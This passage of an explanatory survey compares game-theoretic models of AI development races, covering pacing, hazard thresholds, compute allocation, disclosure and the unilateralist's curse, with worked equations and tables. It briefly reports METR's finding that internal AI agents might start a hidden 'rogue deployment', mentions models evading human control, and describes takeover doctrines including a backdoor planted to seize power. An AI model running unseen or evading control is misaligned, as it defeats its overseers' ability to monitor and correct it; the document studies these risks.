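In the middle row, safety research has made pacing possible, but racing is still an equilibrium. Firms that are already racing have no reason to slow down unless they expect each other to slow down too. If they keep racing and the hazard is flat, the research doesn't reduce their risk, because they are still above the threshold, where the hazard is 4 percent. If the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, faster safety progress lowers the risk of racing by keeping the firms closer to it.

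Fudenberg and Koh prove that faster safety progress never makes pacing harder to sustain, but they assume that each extra unit of distance above the safety threshold adds no more to the hazard than the one before. Dropping that assumption can reverse the result. Suppose the hazard is 0.006 times the square of the distance, which gives 0.6 percent a year one unit above the threshold and 15 percent five units above. At g = 0.5, pacing is worth 6.67 and racing 6.48, so firms can sustain pacing. At g = 0.9, pacing is worth 9.09 and racing 9.29, so they can't. Faster safety progress keeps the hazard tiny for much longer while firms race, which makes racing more attractive. This resembles the risk compensation in Stafford and colleagues' model. Nobody knows which case fits AI, because nobody knows whether danger grows faster and faster as capability outruns safety.

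### A ceiling on the risk

Fudenberg and Koh also calculate an upper bound on the chance of disaster by any given date. It covers every equilibrium, including those where firms respond to the past. The bound assumes that the firms start level on the threshold, r exceeds α, and g exceeds one half.

A firm can guarantee itself a minimum payoff by pausing for a while, because its rival still wants to protect its own profits and the rival's caution also protects the firm that paused. Every equilibrium must give each firm at least this minimum. A path with too much risk would give the firms less than the minimum on average, so it can't be an equilibrium.

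The bound is often loose. Where racing is an equilibrium, the bound can't be lower than the risk of racing, and it can be just as high where racing is not an equilibrium. With g = 0.6 in the example, the second cutoff is 6 percent, so racing is not an equilibrium at a hazard of 10 percent. But the minimum payoff at that hazard is still what racing would bring, so the bound over ten years is 63 percent, the same as the risk of a race. The bound is lower than the risk of racing only if a firm can secure more by pausing than by racing.

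### Hidden capabilities

In the version with hidden capabilities, each firm keeps a new system secret for a fixed time, L, before deploying it. Profits and disaster risk come only from deployed systems. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing can build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival finds out, and the rival can't close that gap by racing in response.

With a flat hazard, secret racing is worth

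B(L) = ∫₀ᴸ exp(−(r − α + gβ + λ₀)s) ds + exp((1 − g)βL) × ∫_L^∞ exp(−(r − α + β + λ₀)s) ds.

The first integral covers the time when the rival is still pacing, and the second covers the time after it starts to race. When the hazard is between the cutoffs, pacing lasts only if B(L) is no more than 1 / (r − g(α − β)). B(L) rises with the lag, so pacing can last only up to a maximum lag. Calculating this maximum with the same r, g and α − β as before shows how much it depends on the harm a rival's progress does.

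| Hazard | Longest lag if β = 0.05 | Longest lag if β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 1.5 years | 4 months |
| 6% | 3.3 years | 8 months |
| 7% | 10 years | 17 months |

Pacing cannot last below the first cutoff, however short the lag. Above the second cutoff, it can last with any lag, because the hazard alone deters a firm from leaving the threshold.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator such as METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already given it access to their most capable internal models for its first Frontier Risk Report, which covered February and March 2026 and came out on 19 May. In the model, such access helps only if rivals learn of a sudden advance quickly,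 so an evaluator that reported every few months would shorten the delay but not eliminate it.

The same report casts doubt on the assumption that hidden systems are harmless. METR concluded that AI agents working inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing. If internal systems carry risk, a firm that races in secret faces the danger before it earns the profit, which makes cheating less tempting but also exposes its rival to a danger the rival can't see.

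Between states, the time available for detection may also shrink. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) studies a verified pause between two countries. It concludes that an agreement holds only while each side still has time to respond to a secret advance, and that this time runs out faster the more alike the countries are. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, the longest tolerable lag does not change as the firms advance, because a given lead always raises profits by the same percentage.

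The result on hidden capabilities is about keeping to a pace both firms have already adopted. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study the different problem of getting racing firms to stop. In their model, stopping is permanent and there is no safety progress to wait for. If firms take a long time to learn that a rival has stopped, then in some equilibria both race until disaster strikes. If they learn quickly and payoffs meet a further condition, both eventually stop.

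Fudenberg and Koh also study a version with a constant hazard in which each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops, whatever the risk. When trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate trust, the firms may either stop immediately or race to disaster. Faster detection can at first destroy the equilibrium where both stop immediately, because a firm loses little by waiting to see what its rival does. That equilibrium returns only once detection is fast enough for a firm to stop first and expect its rival to follow.

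### Changing the assumptions

If a third firm joins and hurts each of the others as much as an existing rival does, profits grow at α − 2β when all three advance together, or 0.05 in the example. The break-even hazard falls from 5 to 2.5 percent, because a joint race now brings each firm less. A leader slowing down alone still gives up (1 − g)α, so the second cutoff stays at 7.5 percent. By the same reasoning as for two firms, the range where both outcomes are possible doubles in width. A third firm would therefore make restraint more valuable to the group, but the group would have to rely on trust in more cases, and each firm would have to trust two others instead of one.

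The firms also know exactly where the threshold is and how dangerous it is to cross it. The pacing profile keeps them right on the threshold, with no margin for error. If they slightly overestimate the threshold, and the hazard jumps to 6 percent once they cross it, they will face a 45 percent chance of disaster over ten years while believing they face none. If the hazard rises gradually from zero, by 6 percentage points per unit of distance, an error of a tenth of a unit gives a risk of about 6 percent over the same period. Staying half a unit below the threshold would cost each firm only 5 percent of its profits. But each firm would then be tempted to use up this margin, since it could do so at no risk if the original estimate was right.

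Research on climate policy suggests that uncertainty about a threshold can undermine cooperation. In a laboratory game in Barrett and Dannenberg's *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), players nearly always cooperated to avoid a dangerous threshold when they knew where it was. Cooperation collapsed when they were unsure of its location, but uncertainty about how much damage crossing it would do made little difference. AI firms face both kinds of uncertainty. Their problem is a little different, because the climate players had to reach a shared target, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms have to match each other's speed. In both cases, though, agreeing on where the threshold is lets each player know what the others will do.

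Nobody in the model controls the speed of safety progress. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by contrast, firms choose how to divide their resources between speed and safety. Safety progress may also depend on capability itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that technological development can lower risk by speeding up safety solutions and by making society rich enough to spend more on safety.

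Suppose the threshold rises at 0.3 plus 0.4 times the leading firm's speed. Firms can still pace at 0.5, because 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5. But if they cross the threshold and pause, it rises at only 0.3. At a hazard of 6 percent, they are still willing to wait about seven months, so they will pause only if they are within 0.18 units of the threshold, compared with 0.31 before. If safety research needs advanced systems to work on, stopping all development restores safety more slowly, so firms will do it only after a smaller overshoot.

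The assumption with the largest effect is that a disaster costs a firm nothing beyond its own future profits. Suppose each firm also counted some extra harm, equal to h times the value of its future under pacing at the time of the disaster. The break-even hazard would then be

(1 − g)(α − β) / (1 + h).

If h is 9, it falls from 5 percent a year to 0.5 percent. Firms that ignore this harm will race at any hazard between the two, and at 4 percent a year the chance of disaster within ten years is one in three. Better monitoring and more trust would not help in that case, because at hazards below 5 percent both firms would rather race than pace, even if each were certain the other would pace.

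## Competition for a prize: how rivalry moves resources from safety to speed

The safety threshold in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* rises at the same rate whatever the firms do. But in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a May 2026 working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, each firm must divide its own limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster but delays AGI.

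### More firms and the critical market size

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that dividing the same total resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster on arrival. For a sole developer, taking more care only delays the prize, but a developer with rivals may also lose the prize to one of them, and each additional rival makes that more likely.

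When the number of firms exceeds what the paper calls the critical market size, achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them, but they race anyway. Dziuda explains that a disaster would hurt a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race, so it may as well try to win (Harris School of Public Policy, 2026). The two players in Tan's model race at a loss for much the same reason.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer below the critical size and more dangerous above it.

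A small race with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Each firm puts a share f of its resources, R, into speed and the rest into safety. It reaches AGI at a rate of f × R per year, and if it gets there first, the risk of disaster is f. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the others, a disaster costs every firm 1, and firms discount the future at a rate r of 10 percent a year. With n firms, the expected payoff of firm i is

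[fᵢ(1 − fᵢ) − (f₁² + … + fₙ²)] / [r/R + (f₁ + … + fₙ)].

The first part of the numerator represents the firm's hope of a safe win, and the second represents the danger from every firm, including itself. If all firms choose the same f, none gains by changing its own when

(1 − 4f)(r/R + nf) = f(1 − f) − nf².

| Firms | Disaster risk if R = 0.1 | Disaster risk if R = 1 | Expected payoff to each firm when someone reaches AGI (R = 0.1) |
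|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.5% | 14.5% | 0.55 |
| 2 | 23.9% | 21.4% | 0.14 |
| 3 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 0 |
| 4 | 25.9% | 27.0% | −0.07 |
| 6 | 27.4% | 29.1% | −0.15 |

The effect of larger budgets (R) on safety changes direction at three firms. With two firms, each expects to gain when AGI arrives, so the delay caused by safety work hurts them. It hurts less if they have enough resources to reach AGI soon anyway, so larger budgets make them more careful. With four firms, each expects to lose when AGI arrives, so delay gives them an extra reason to invest in safety, and larger budgets weaken that reason. With three firms, each expects neither gain nor loss on average, so delay doesn't matter to them and R has no effect on their safety investment.

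The four firms would all be better off if nobody built AGI. But if one of them drops out while the others carry on as before, its expected payoff falls from −0.04 to −0.11, because it gives up its chance of winning and the other three can still cause a disaster. If the four merge into two firms with the same total resources, the risk of disaster falls from 25.9 to 23.2 percent.

If each firm loses D in a disaster instead of 1, the critical size in this example is 2 + 1/D. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the ratio Papenhausen used, the critical size is about 2.1, so even three firms would be above it. Whether limits on computing power make an industry safer therefore depends on both the number of firms and how bad they think a disaster would be.

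### State hazard, step hazard and safety knowledge

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantitatively models a race between three AI labs. The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts with a system able to automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among serving customers, research that makes its systems more capable, and safety research. Total computing power doubles every six months.

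A lab chooses once what share of its compute goes to capability research and keeps that share for the whole period. Safety always gets 5 percent, and customers get the rest. A lab that races faster therefore takes compute from customers. Faster racing still makes a disaster more likely, because it leaves less time to learn how to make systems safe.

Gan splits the danger into two kinds. State hazard is the danger of having a system of a given capability in use, and it adds up month by month. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet, and it adds up with each gain in capability. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both:

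hazard rate = [state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress] × exp(−S).

Safety research adds about 0.086 to S each month, or 1.03 a year, and a year's research cuts both kinds of risk to about 36 percent of what they would otherwise be. Suppose a lab's current system adds a risk of 2 percent a month and training the next one adds another 2 percent. If the lab pauses training for a year, the training risk disappears at once, and the risk from the current system falls gradually to 0.7 percent a month. When training resumes at the old speed, it also adds only 0.7 percent.

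Slowing down therefore lets the lab reach each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also lengthens the lab's exposure to the risks at that level. Gan defines the "value of a month" as the net reduction in the total hazard of the takeoff from one more month of delay. At racing speed it is 8.3 percent. Extra knowledge lowers the hazard by about 10.8 percent, and longer exposure raises it by about 2.6 percent (the figures are rounded). One month of delay would lower the risk of disaster from 75 to about 73 percent.

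In this model, slowing down is worthwhile only if the labs use the extra time to learn from safety research. Otherwise, delay would only lengthen the exposure, and neither racing labs nor a regulator acting for them would want it.

### Two reasons to go too fast

A disaster caused by any lab destroys what all three have at stake. If there is no disaster, each lab keeps its business, and one of them also wins a prize for commercial leadership. Gan sets the prize at half of everything the labs have at stake. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. A one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

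Arriving a month earlier gains a lab 2.75 percent of its expected payoff. Of this, 0.25 comes from getting the payoff sooner and 2.5 from better odds of winning the prize. The lab also adds to the risk of disaster, but two-thirds of the resulting loss falls on its rivals, and it ignores that part. It therefore keeps speeding up until a third of the value of a month equals its gain:

value of a month = 3 × (0.25 + 2.5) = 8.25 percent.

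For N labs, the general condition is

value of a month = N × [r + κπ(N − 1)/N],

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake.

A common rule, which sets the same research share for all the labs, removes both distortions. The labs all arrive together, so none gains from speed, and the rule reflects the loss to all three. The best rule for the labs as a group slows them until a month of delay is worth only 0.25 percent. Gan also removes each distortion separately.

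| | Value of a month where labs settle | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each lab counts the loss to its rivals | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Racing, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

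A research share of 0.06 percent is close to a halt at first. But after 69 months of doubling every six months, each lab has almost 2,900 times as much compute as at the start, so 0.06 percent of it is more than the lab's entire original supply. Gan assumes that compute keeps growing at this rate even while capability hardly improves. Investors might not pay for this growth, and the takeoff would then last even longer.

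If the rule may delay arrival by at most a year, labs put 7.7 percent of compute into research, and the risk is 47 percent. This limited rule lowers the risk by 28 percentage points, compared with 69 for the unlimited rule.

Adding labs makes the race faster in this model too, although each new lab brings its own compute instead of taking some from the others. With two labs, 11 percent of compute goes into research and the risk of disaster is 53 percent. With four, the labs put in as much compute as they can, 95 percent, and the risk is 81 percent. These figures assume that adding a lab does not in itself add danger. If each lab does add a fixed amount of danger, labs may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in Gan's examples with up to five labs.

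The labs also offset part of any gain in safety. If safety research became 25 percent more productive, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent at an unchanged speed, but it falls only to 66 percent because the labs respond by putting 61 percent of compute into capability research. Requiring every lab to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety lowers the risk of the race to 53.6 percent. Adding a common rule on research shares lowers it to 4.1 percent. Gan therefore expects that the White House Accord of September 2026, which audits safety but does not limit speed, will not slow the race.

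### Why the contest gets 91 percent of the blame, or 39

Gan asks how much of the difference between racing and the common rule is due to the contest for the prize. The answer depends on which distortion one removes first.

Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 63 points, or 91 percent, of the 69-point gap. Making labs count their rivals' losses then closes the remaining 6 points.

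In the opposite order, making labs count their rivals' losses lowers the risk from 75 to 33 percent, and removing the contest then lowers it to 5.8 percent. The contest accounts for only 39 percent of the gap in this order.

The two distortions multiply each other. A lab in the race gains 2.5 percent a month from better odds, and ignoring two-thirds of the harm makes that gain count three times as much against the danger. Removing either distortion also removes this multiplication, so its effect is attributed to whichever distortion is removed first. Gan averages the two orders and attributes about 65 percent of the gap to the contest. The average is a reasonable convention, but nothing about the labs or the model makes it preferable to either order. For a regulator who can change only one of the two, the relevant figure is the remaining risk, which would be 12 percent without the contest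 or 33 percent if labs had to count their rivals' losses.

The contest also matters less if AI is less dangerous. When Gan refits the model to a 25 percent risk of disaster at full speed, the contest accounts for 69 percent of the gap if it is removed first, 20 percent if it is removed second, and 44 percent on average.

### A speed that goes in as an assumption

Gan assumes that labs put half their compute into research, then sets the strength of the contest so that this is their best choice. The model therefore doesn't explain why they do it. Discounting and ignored losses account for only 0.75 of the 8.3 percent, so the contest has to account for the other 7.5. Gan acknowledges that the assumed speed largely determines this split.

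Any other reason for haste, such as a founder's ambition, pressure from investors or a belief that the risk is low, would show up in this calculation as part of the contest. If the risk at full speed were 10 percent, a month of delay at the assumed speed would be worth 0.63 percent, less than the 0.75 percent at which labs would settle without a contest. Labs that believed the risk was 10 percent would therefore put more than half their compute into research even if there were no advantage in being first. The contest is needed to explain the assumed speed only if labs put the risk at full speed above about 11.8 percent. That is slightly above the 5 to 10 percent that the median AI researcher gives in surveys cited by Gan, although those answers do not refer to a takeoff at full speed. The contest's share of the gap between racing and the common rule is small just above that threshold and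 reaches 35 percent at a risk of 15 percent, if the contest is removed first.

The results are sensitive to the fitted value for how much a head start matters. If a head start mattered half as much, labs would put 8 percent of compute into research instead of 50, and the risk would be 49 percent. If it mattered twice as much, they would go as fast as they could. Nobody has measured how much a month's lead improves a real lab's chances of commercial leadership.

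The risk figures also come from a scenario. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supplied the 18 months, the three companies and the 75 percent in a worked example for a regulatory proposal. It also judged that its proposed rules would cut the risk to 40 percent. Gan uses the 40 percent figure to set how quickly labs learn about safety, assuming that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff would achieve the same reduction. If such a pause would leave the risk above about 49 percent, labs would not choose the assumed speed, however strong the contest.

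The same problem arises when the takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months. The same total danger is then spread over fewer months, so each month of exposure is worse and delay helps less. In a nine-month takeoff, a lab whose rivals put half their compute into research would do better either to slow almost to a stop or to go as fast as possible. This limits the model considerably, because the median takeoff forecasts that Gan cites range from 9 to 18 months, and the baseline is 18.

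When Gan leaves the strength of the contest at its original value, labs race at the maximum speed in takeoffs of 9 and 12 months, with a risk of 77 to 79 percent. A common rule still lowers the risk below 10 percent. Racing therefore remains much more dangerous than a common rule when the takeoff is short, as long as the other assumptions hold.

### If one lab slows down

Suppose one lab adopts the 0.06 percent research share on its own. Its two rivals slow from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk of disaster falls from 75 to 57 percent. That drop is about 27 percent of what the common rule would achieve. Most of it comes directly from the lab that slowed down. If its rivals did not react, the risk would still fall to 61 percent, because Gan assumes that each lab contributes a third of the danger.

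According to the Harris School of Public Policy, Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that when one firm credibly commits to slowing down, its rivals should slow down too, which can leave every firm better off. In Gan's model, rivals may slow down or speed up. When one lab slows, its rivals become more likely to win, so they have more to lose from a disaster and more reason to be cautious. But in a large field, their improved odds can also make a further head start more valuable. If the prize is small compared with the rest of a lab's business, this second effect is stronger, and rivals respond to a small slowdown by speeding up. With Gan's figures, the two effects exactly cancel for a small slowdown, and rivals slow down only in response to a large one.

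Gan adds that a voluntary promise by all the labs to adopt the common pace wouldn't last, since each could gain by speeding up again. But labs in this model choose their research share only once, so they can't punish a rival that breaks its promise. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can, and under some conditions the threat of a return to racing sustains their restraint. Gan's result therefore shows that such a promise needs enforcement, which the labs themselves could provide.

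### If every lab publishes everything

Gan considers a different remedy, in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. All three labs then work from the same findings and arrive at the same time, so none can get ahead and the contest ends.

Publication also makes each lab take the whole danger into account. With private research, a lab that speeds up gets the full benefit of arriving earlier but bears only a third of the harm. With shared research, the same extra work brings every lab's arrival forward, but by only a third as much. The lab's benefit then shrinks to match its share of the harm, so the labs choose the same pace as they would under a common rule.

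This need not contradict Armstrong and colleagues' warning about openness, because different information is public in the two models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how capable their rivals are and can still overtake them by cutting safety, whereas labs in Gan's model share the findings themselves, which makes overtaking impossible.

Real publication would fall short of this. A lab that delayed publishing a finding would have a head start until it published, and any research kept private would bring back the incentive to race. A lab would also gain by withholding a finding while its rivals published theirs, so publication, like a common rule, needs enforcement. Gan notes that published findings would also reach foreign rivals, but leaves those rivals out of the model. A foreign lab that used the findings without publishing its own could get ahead of all three labs, which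 would then have a reason to race again.

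## What the models share, where they disagree, and what they all leave out

The table compares how the main formal models treat safety, disaster and restraint.

| Model | What is binary | What is graded | Who suffers a disaster | Can players revise their choices? | Can restraint be an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papenhausen | Build or pause; outcome | Chance of disaster | Both sides | No | Yes, above the switch point |
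| Roussel and colleagues | Race or pause; outcome | Capability gap, winner's advantage, cost of disaster | Both states | No | Yes, if a disaster costs enough |
| Tan | Lead or follow; outcome | Chance of disaster | Both players | No | No, because someone always deploys |
| Han and colleagues | SAFE or UNSAFE in each round; outcome | Risk of disaster | Only the careless developer, in the basic version | Yes, by fixed rules and imitation | SAFE play spreads above a risk threshold |
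| Armstrong and colleagues | Outcome | Safety level | All teams | No | Full safety only if enmity is low or capability counts for a lot |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Outcome | Safety level, role of luck | Both states | No | Full safety if luck matters enough |
| Stafford and colleagues | Deploy or wait; disaster or none | Risk of each version | Both states | Yes | Yes, if enmity is low enough |
| Fudenberg and Koh | System below or above the threshold; outcome | Speed, hazard above the threshold | Both firms | Yes | Yes, above the first hazard cutoff |
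| Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors | Outcome | Split between speed and safety | All firms | No | Partial, and weaker with more firms |
| Gan | Outcome | Research share, monthly hazard | All labs | No | Not without enforcement |

In every model, a disaster either happens or doesn't. The models differ much more in what players can choose, and this affects whether restraint lasts.

Roussel and colleagues find that a mutual pause can be stable even though states choose only once and can't punish each other. Part of the reason is that their states can only race or pause. In an example with two equal states, a winner's advantage of 1, σ = 0.1 and a disaster whose harm is twice the value of a safe win, a state whose rival pauses gets 0.50 by pausing and 0.45 by racing at a safety level of 0.85, so the pause holds. But if the state could lower its safety level to just 0.95, its chance of winning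 would rise to 62 percent and its payoff to 0.53.

With the binary choice, full safety on both sides is an equilibrium when C, the cost of a disaster, is at least 1.59. If these states could choose any safety level, C would have to be at least 4. Roussel and colleagues expect that a third option, continuing development with more safety, would be rational only under very specific circumstances. In this example, however, a safety level of 0.95 is a better reply to a pausing rival than either pausing or racing whenever C is between about 1.1 and 2.9. So a pause that looks stable when the only alternative is an all-out race may fail because of small violations.

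### Which conclusions depend on the assumptions

A larger reward for being first weakens safety under most changes of assumption. Armstrong and colleagues model this reward as enmity, Roussel and colleagues as the winner's advantage, and Gan as a commercial prize. In all three models, raising it makes restraint harder.

There are exceptions. In Stafford and Trager's model of knowledge sharing, a leader with more to lose from a race may be more willing to make a deal. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, which has no final prize, a rival's progress can hurt a firm more without making pacing harder to achieve. With α = 0.15 and g = 0.5, raising β from 0.05 to 0.10 lowers the hazard at which pacing becomes possible from 5 to 2.5 percent a year, because each firm gains less when both race. Racing remains an equilibrium up to a hazard of 7.5 percent a year in both cases.

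More information can help or harm, depending on what becomes public and how much a lead matters. Making capabilities public tends to raise the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the slightest lead wins, but can lower it in Emery-Xu and colleagues' version, where luck also affects who wins. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it helps firms keep to a safe pace. In Gan's model, publishing the research itself ends the contest between labs.

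Adding competitors usually raises the risk. Armstrong and colleagues' model has an exception when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In Gan's model, whether each lab races harder when there are more labs depends on whether a new lab brings extra danger.

In the models by Papenhausen, by Han and colleagues, and by Fudenberg and Koh, a higher risk of disaster encourages restraint. In Tan's model, which leaves out the case where neither player deploys, a worse disaster does not deter either player. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a riskier technology can lower the total risk, because states can fall back on a less advanced version.

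Patience has mixed effects too. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if the hazard grows with distance above the threshold, more patient firms find pacing easier to sustain, because they give more weight to the dangerous later years of a race. If the hazard is flat, patience doesn't change the cutoffs. In Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors' model, impatience could make firms more careful when the market is above a critical size, because firms that discount the future more heavily gain more by postponing an expected loss.

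### The same system in different surroundings

Grading a system's risk still assumes that the risk is a property of the system. In *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that risk usually depends on where and how people use the system.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing. A phishing email may look like any other work email, with an urgent deadline and an attachment to open. The harm is in the attachment, which the AI model writing the email has no access to. The only way to stop the model from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing emails at all, so Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mainly on defences elsewhere, such as email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses.

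They limit this argument mostly to misuse and say it applies less strongly to accidents. They also accept that some material, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse images, is harmful however it is used. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some precautions belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that ruling out either is unhelpful.

Cullen's correction matters here because race models are mostly about losing control of AI rather than phishing. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts two ways of assessing safety. Engineers traditionally assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather. Frontier AI researchers usually assess properties that matter across many uses, such as a model's ability to evade human control. A single scale of capability makes more sense for that ability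 than for writing phishing emails.

The same underlying model can carry different risks depending on its safeguards and users. According to Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, Anthropic said its Mythos Preview model was too dangerous to release publicly, largely because of its cybersecurity capabilities. Two months later it released Fable, a version of Mythos with guardrails. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes checking users as well as their requests, for instance by verifying where users work, because the same request can be harmless from one person and dangerous from another.

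Fudenberg and Koh's safety threshold can represent institutional preparedness as well as alignment research, so it can partly account for a system's surroundings. But both firms face the same threshold, even though equally capable systems will pose different risks if one firm sells access only to verified customers and the other lets anyone download its model.

### The most optimistic developer

A graded estimate of risk can still be wrong, and developers' estimates will differ. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show why this is dangerous, through what they call the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several people can act alone, the person with the most favourable estimate may go ahead when nobody should, even if everyone wants only the common good.

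Suppose that building a system does more good than harm only if the risk of disaster is below 10 percent. The true risk is 15 percent, and developers' independent estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Each developer then has a 16 percent chance of estimating the risk at below 10 percent and building. With N developers, the chance that at least one builds is

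1 − 0.84ᴺ.

That gives about 50 percent with four developers and 58 percent with five. The average estimate is accurate, but the lowest one determines the outcome.

Bostrom and colleagues also calculate how cautious each developer should be. Suppose four developers initially consider a risk of about 10 percent most likely, with the same spread of 5 points, and the value of building falls steadily as the risk rises. Each should then build only if its own estimate of the risk is below 5 percent. If the true risk is 15 percent, this rule lowers the chance that anyone builds from about 50 to 9 percent. If the true risk is 5 percent, someone still builds 94 percent of the time, so the extra caution seldom blocks a good project.

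The curse is weaker if developers make the same mistakes. If all four relied on the same faulty test, the chance that at least one would build would stay at 16 percent. But real disagreement can be much wider than in this example. In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues list published estimates of the chance of human extinction from uncontrolled superintelligence, ranging from 0 for Yann LeCun to more than 95 percent for Eliezer Yudkowsky. If the spread in the example were 15 points instead of 5, the chance that at least one of five developers would build would be 90 percent.

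One of Bostrom and colleagues' historical cases also involves a race. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that a nuclear chain reaction might produce an explosion of unprecedented power, and he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's own project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether speaking out was a mistake.

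*Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* argues that the curse doesn't apply to all agents. People who understand the problem can correct for it, and the lower limit of 5 percent is one such correction. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their advice to conform.

That advice is harder to follow in a race. A developer that waits until its estimate falls below 5 percent may lose to one that builds at 9 percent, so each developer would need some assurance that its rivals were using the same limit.

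### When safety work improves the product

Most of the models assume that safety is costly, but some safety work also makes AI systems more useful. For example, Amadori and colleagues say that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, made ChatGPT possible.

Anthropic's guardrails may be another example, since they came before the public release of a model Anthropic had held back. This suggests safety work can open a market, but it is weak evidence that guardrails improve a model's performance. Stratechery also has some sympathy for cynics who think Anthropic's warnings are partly marketing.

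Safety measures that didn't slow teams down would make a race less dangerous without ending it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two equal teams with public capabilities cut their safety to zero. If the first 0.3 of safety didn't slow them down, they would keep that much and drop the rest, and the risk of disaster would be 70 percent instead of 100.

Gan's model shows how much the result can depend on what labs are assumed to give up for safety. Labs' payoffs in the model include nothing for serving customers, so if labs could choose, they would move all the computing power they use for customers into safety. Gan avoids this by fixing the safety share, so the model can be used to estimate what more safety work would do, but not how much of it a profit-seeking lab would choose.

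### Harms that do not fit one scale

A race model usually has one kind of disaster with one cost. Stamos, in *AI Safety Part I*, a set of lecture slides, separates four kinds of harm:

- an AI system pursues goals that people did not intend;
- an AI system has an accident, such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian;
- a person misuses AI, for example to commit fraud with faked video;
- widespread use changes society, for example by displacing workers.

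Mass unemployment, loss of control over AI systems, and fraud have different causes and timescales. Mass unemployment may build up over years without a single moment of disaster, so a hazard rate describes it poorly. Slowing the development of stronger systems might reduce the danger of losing control of them without reducing fraud committed with existing systems.

Comparing projects is difficult for the same reason. Suppose one project has a 1 percent chance of causing a loss of control and a 10 percent chance of enabling a major fraud, while another has chances of 2 percent and 1 percent. The first is safer only to someone who considers a loss of control more than nine times as bad as the fraud. More precise probabilities can't settle that judgement, and the people who would suffer from the fraud might weigh the two harms differently from the developers.

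### Is there a decisive prize?

In many race models, winning is worth a great deal. Amadori and colleagues use "dominance doctrine" for the belief that the first to build superintelligence could overpower everyone else. Its supporters expect AI systems to take over AI research, so the leader's better systems would widen its lead. They think the leader could then develop weapons that disabled its rivals' defences with little harm to itself, and stop all other AI programmes by force or threat.

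This can happen even if the lead stays the same length in months. If capability doubles every six months, a developer six months ahead is twice as capable as its rival. If doubling later takes one month, the same six-month lead makes it 64 times as capable. It is less clear whether that would be enough to disarm a nuclear power, and the rival might shorten the lead by stealing or copying the leader's work.

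The doctrine also assumes that the winner can control its system. People who hold what Amadori and colleagues call the "extinction doctrine" expect similarly fast progress but think humanity will lose control. The winner might not be secure even if it can control its system. Amadori and colleagues describe how an engineer could plant a backdoor in the system and use it to seize power.

The belief that the winner will gain a decisive military advantage seems to justify a race, but it is also a reason to avoid one. Katzke and Futerman argue that this belief makes racing more dangerous because it raises the risks of war between great powers, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. For example, a state that expects to lose everything when its rival finishes has an obvious reason to attack first.

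Others doubt that the prize is decisive. Those who hold what Amadori and colleagues call the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work without allowing one state to prevail over all others. Roussel and colleagues say that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), raise important challenges to the idea of a decisive advantage. (Dung is also a co-author of Roussel and colleagues' paper.)

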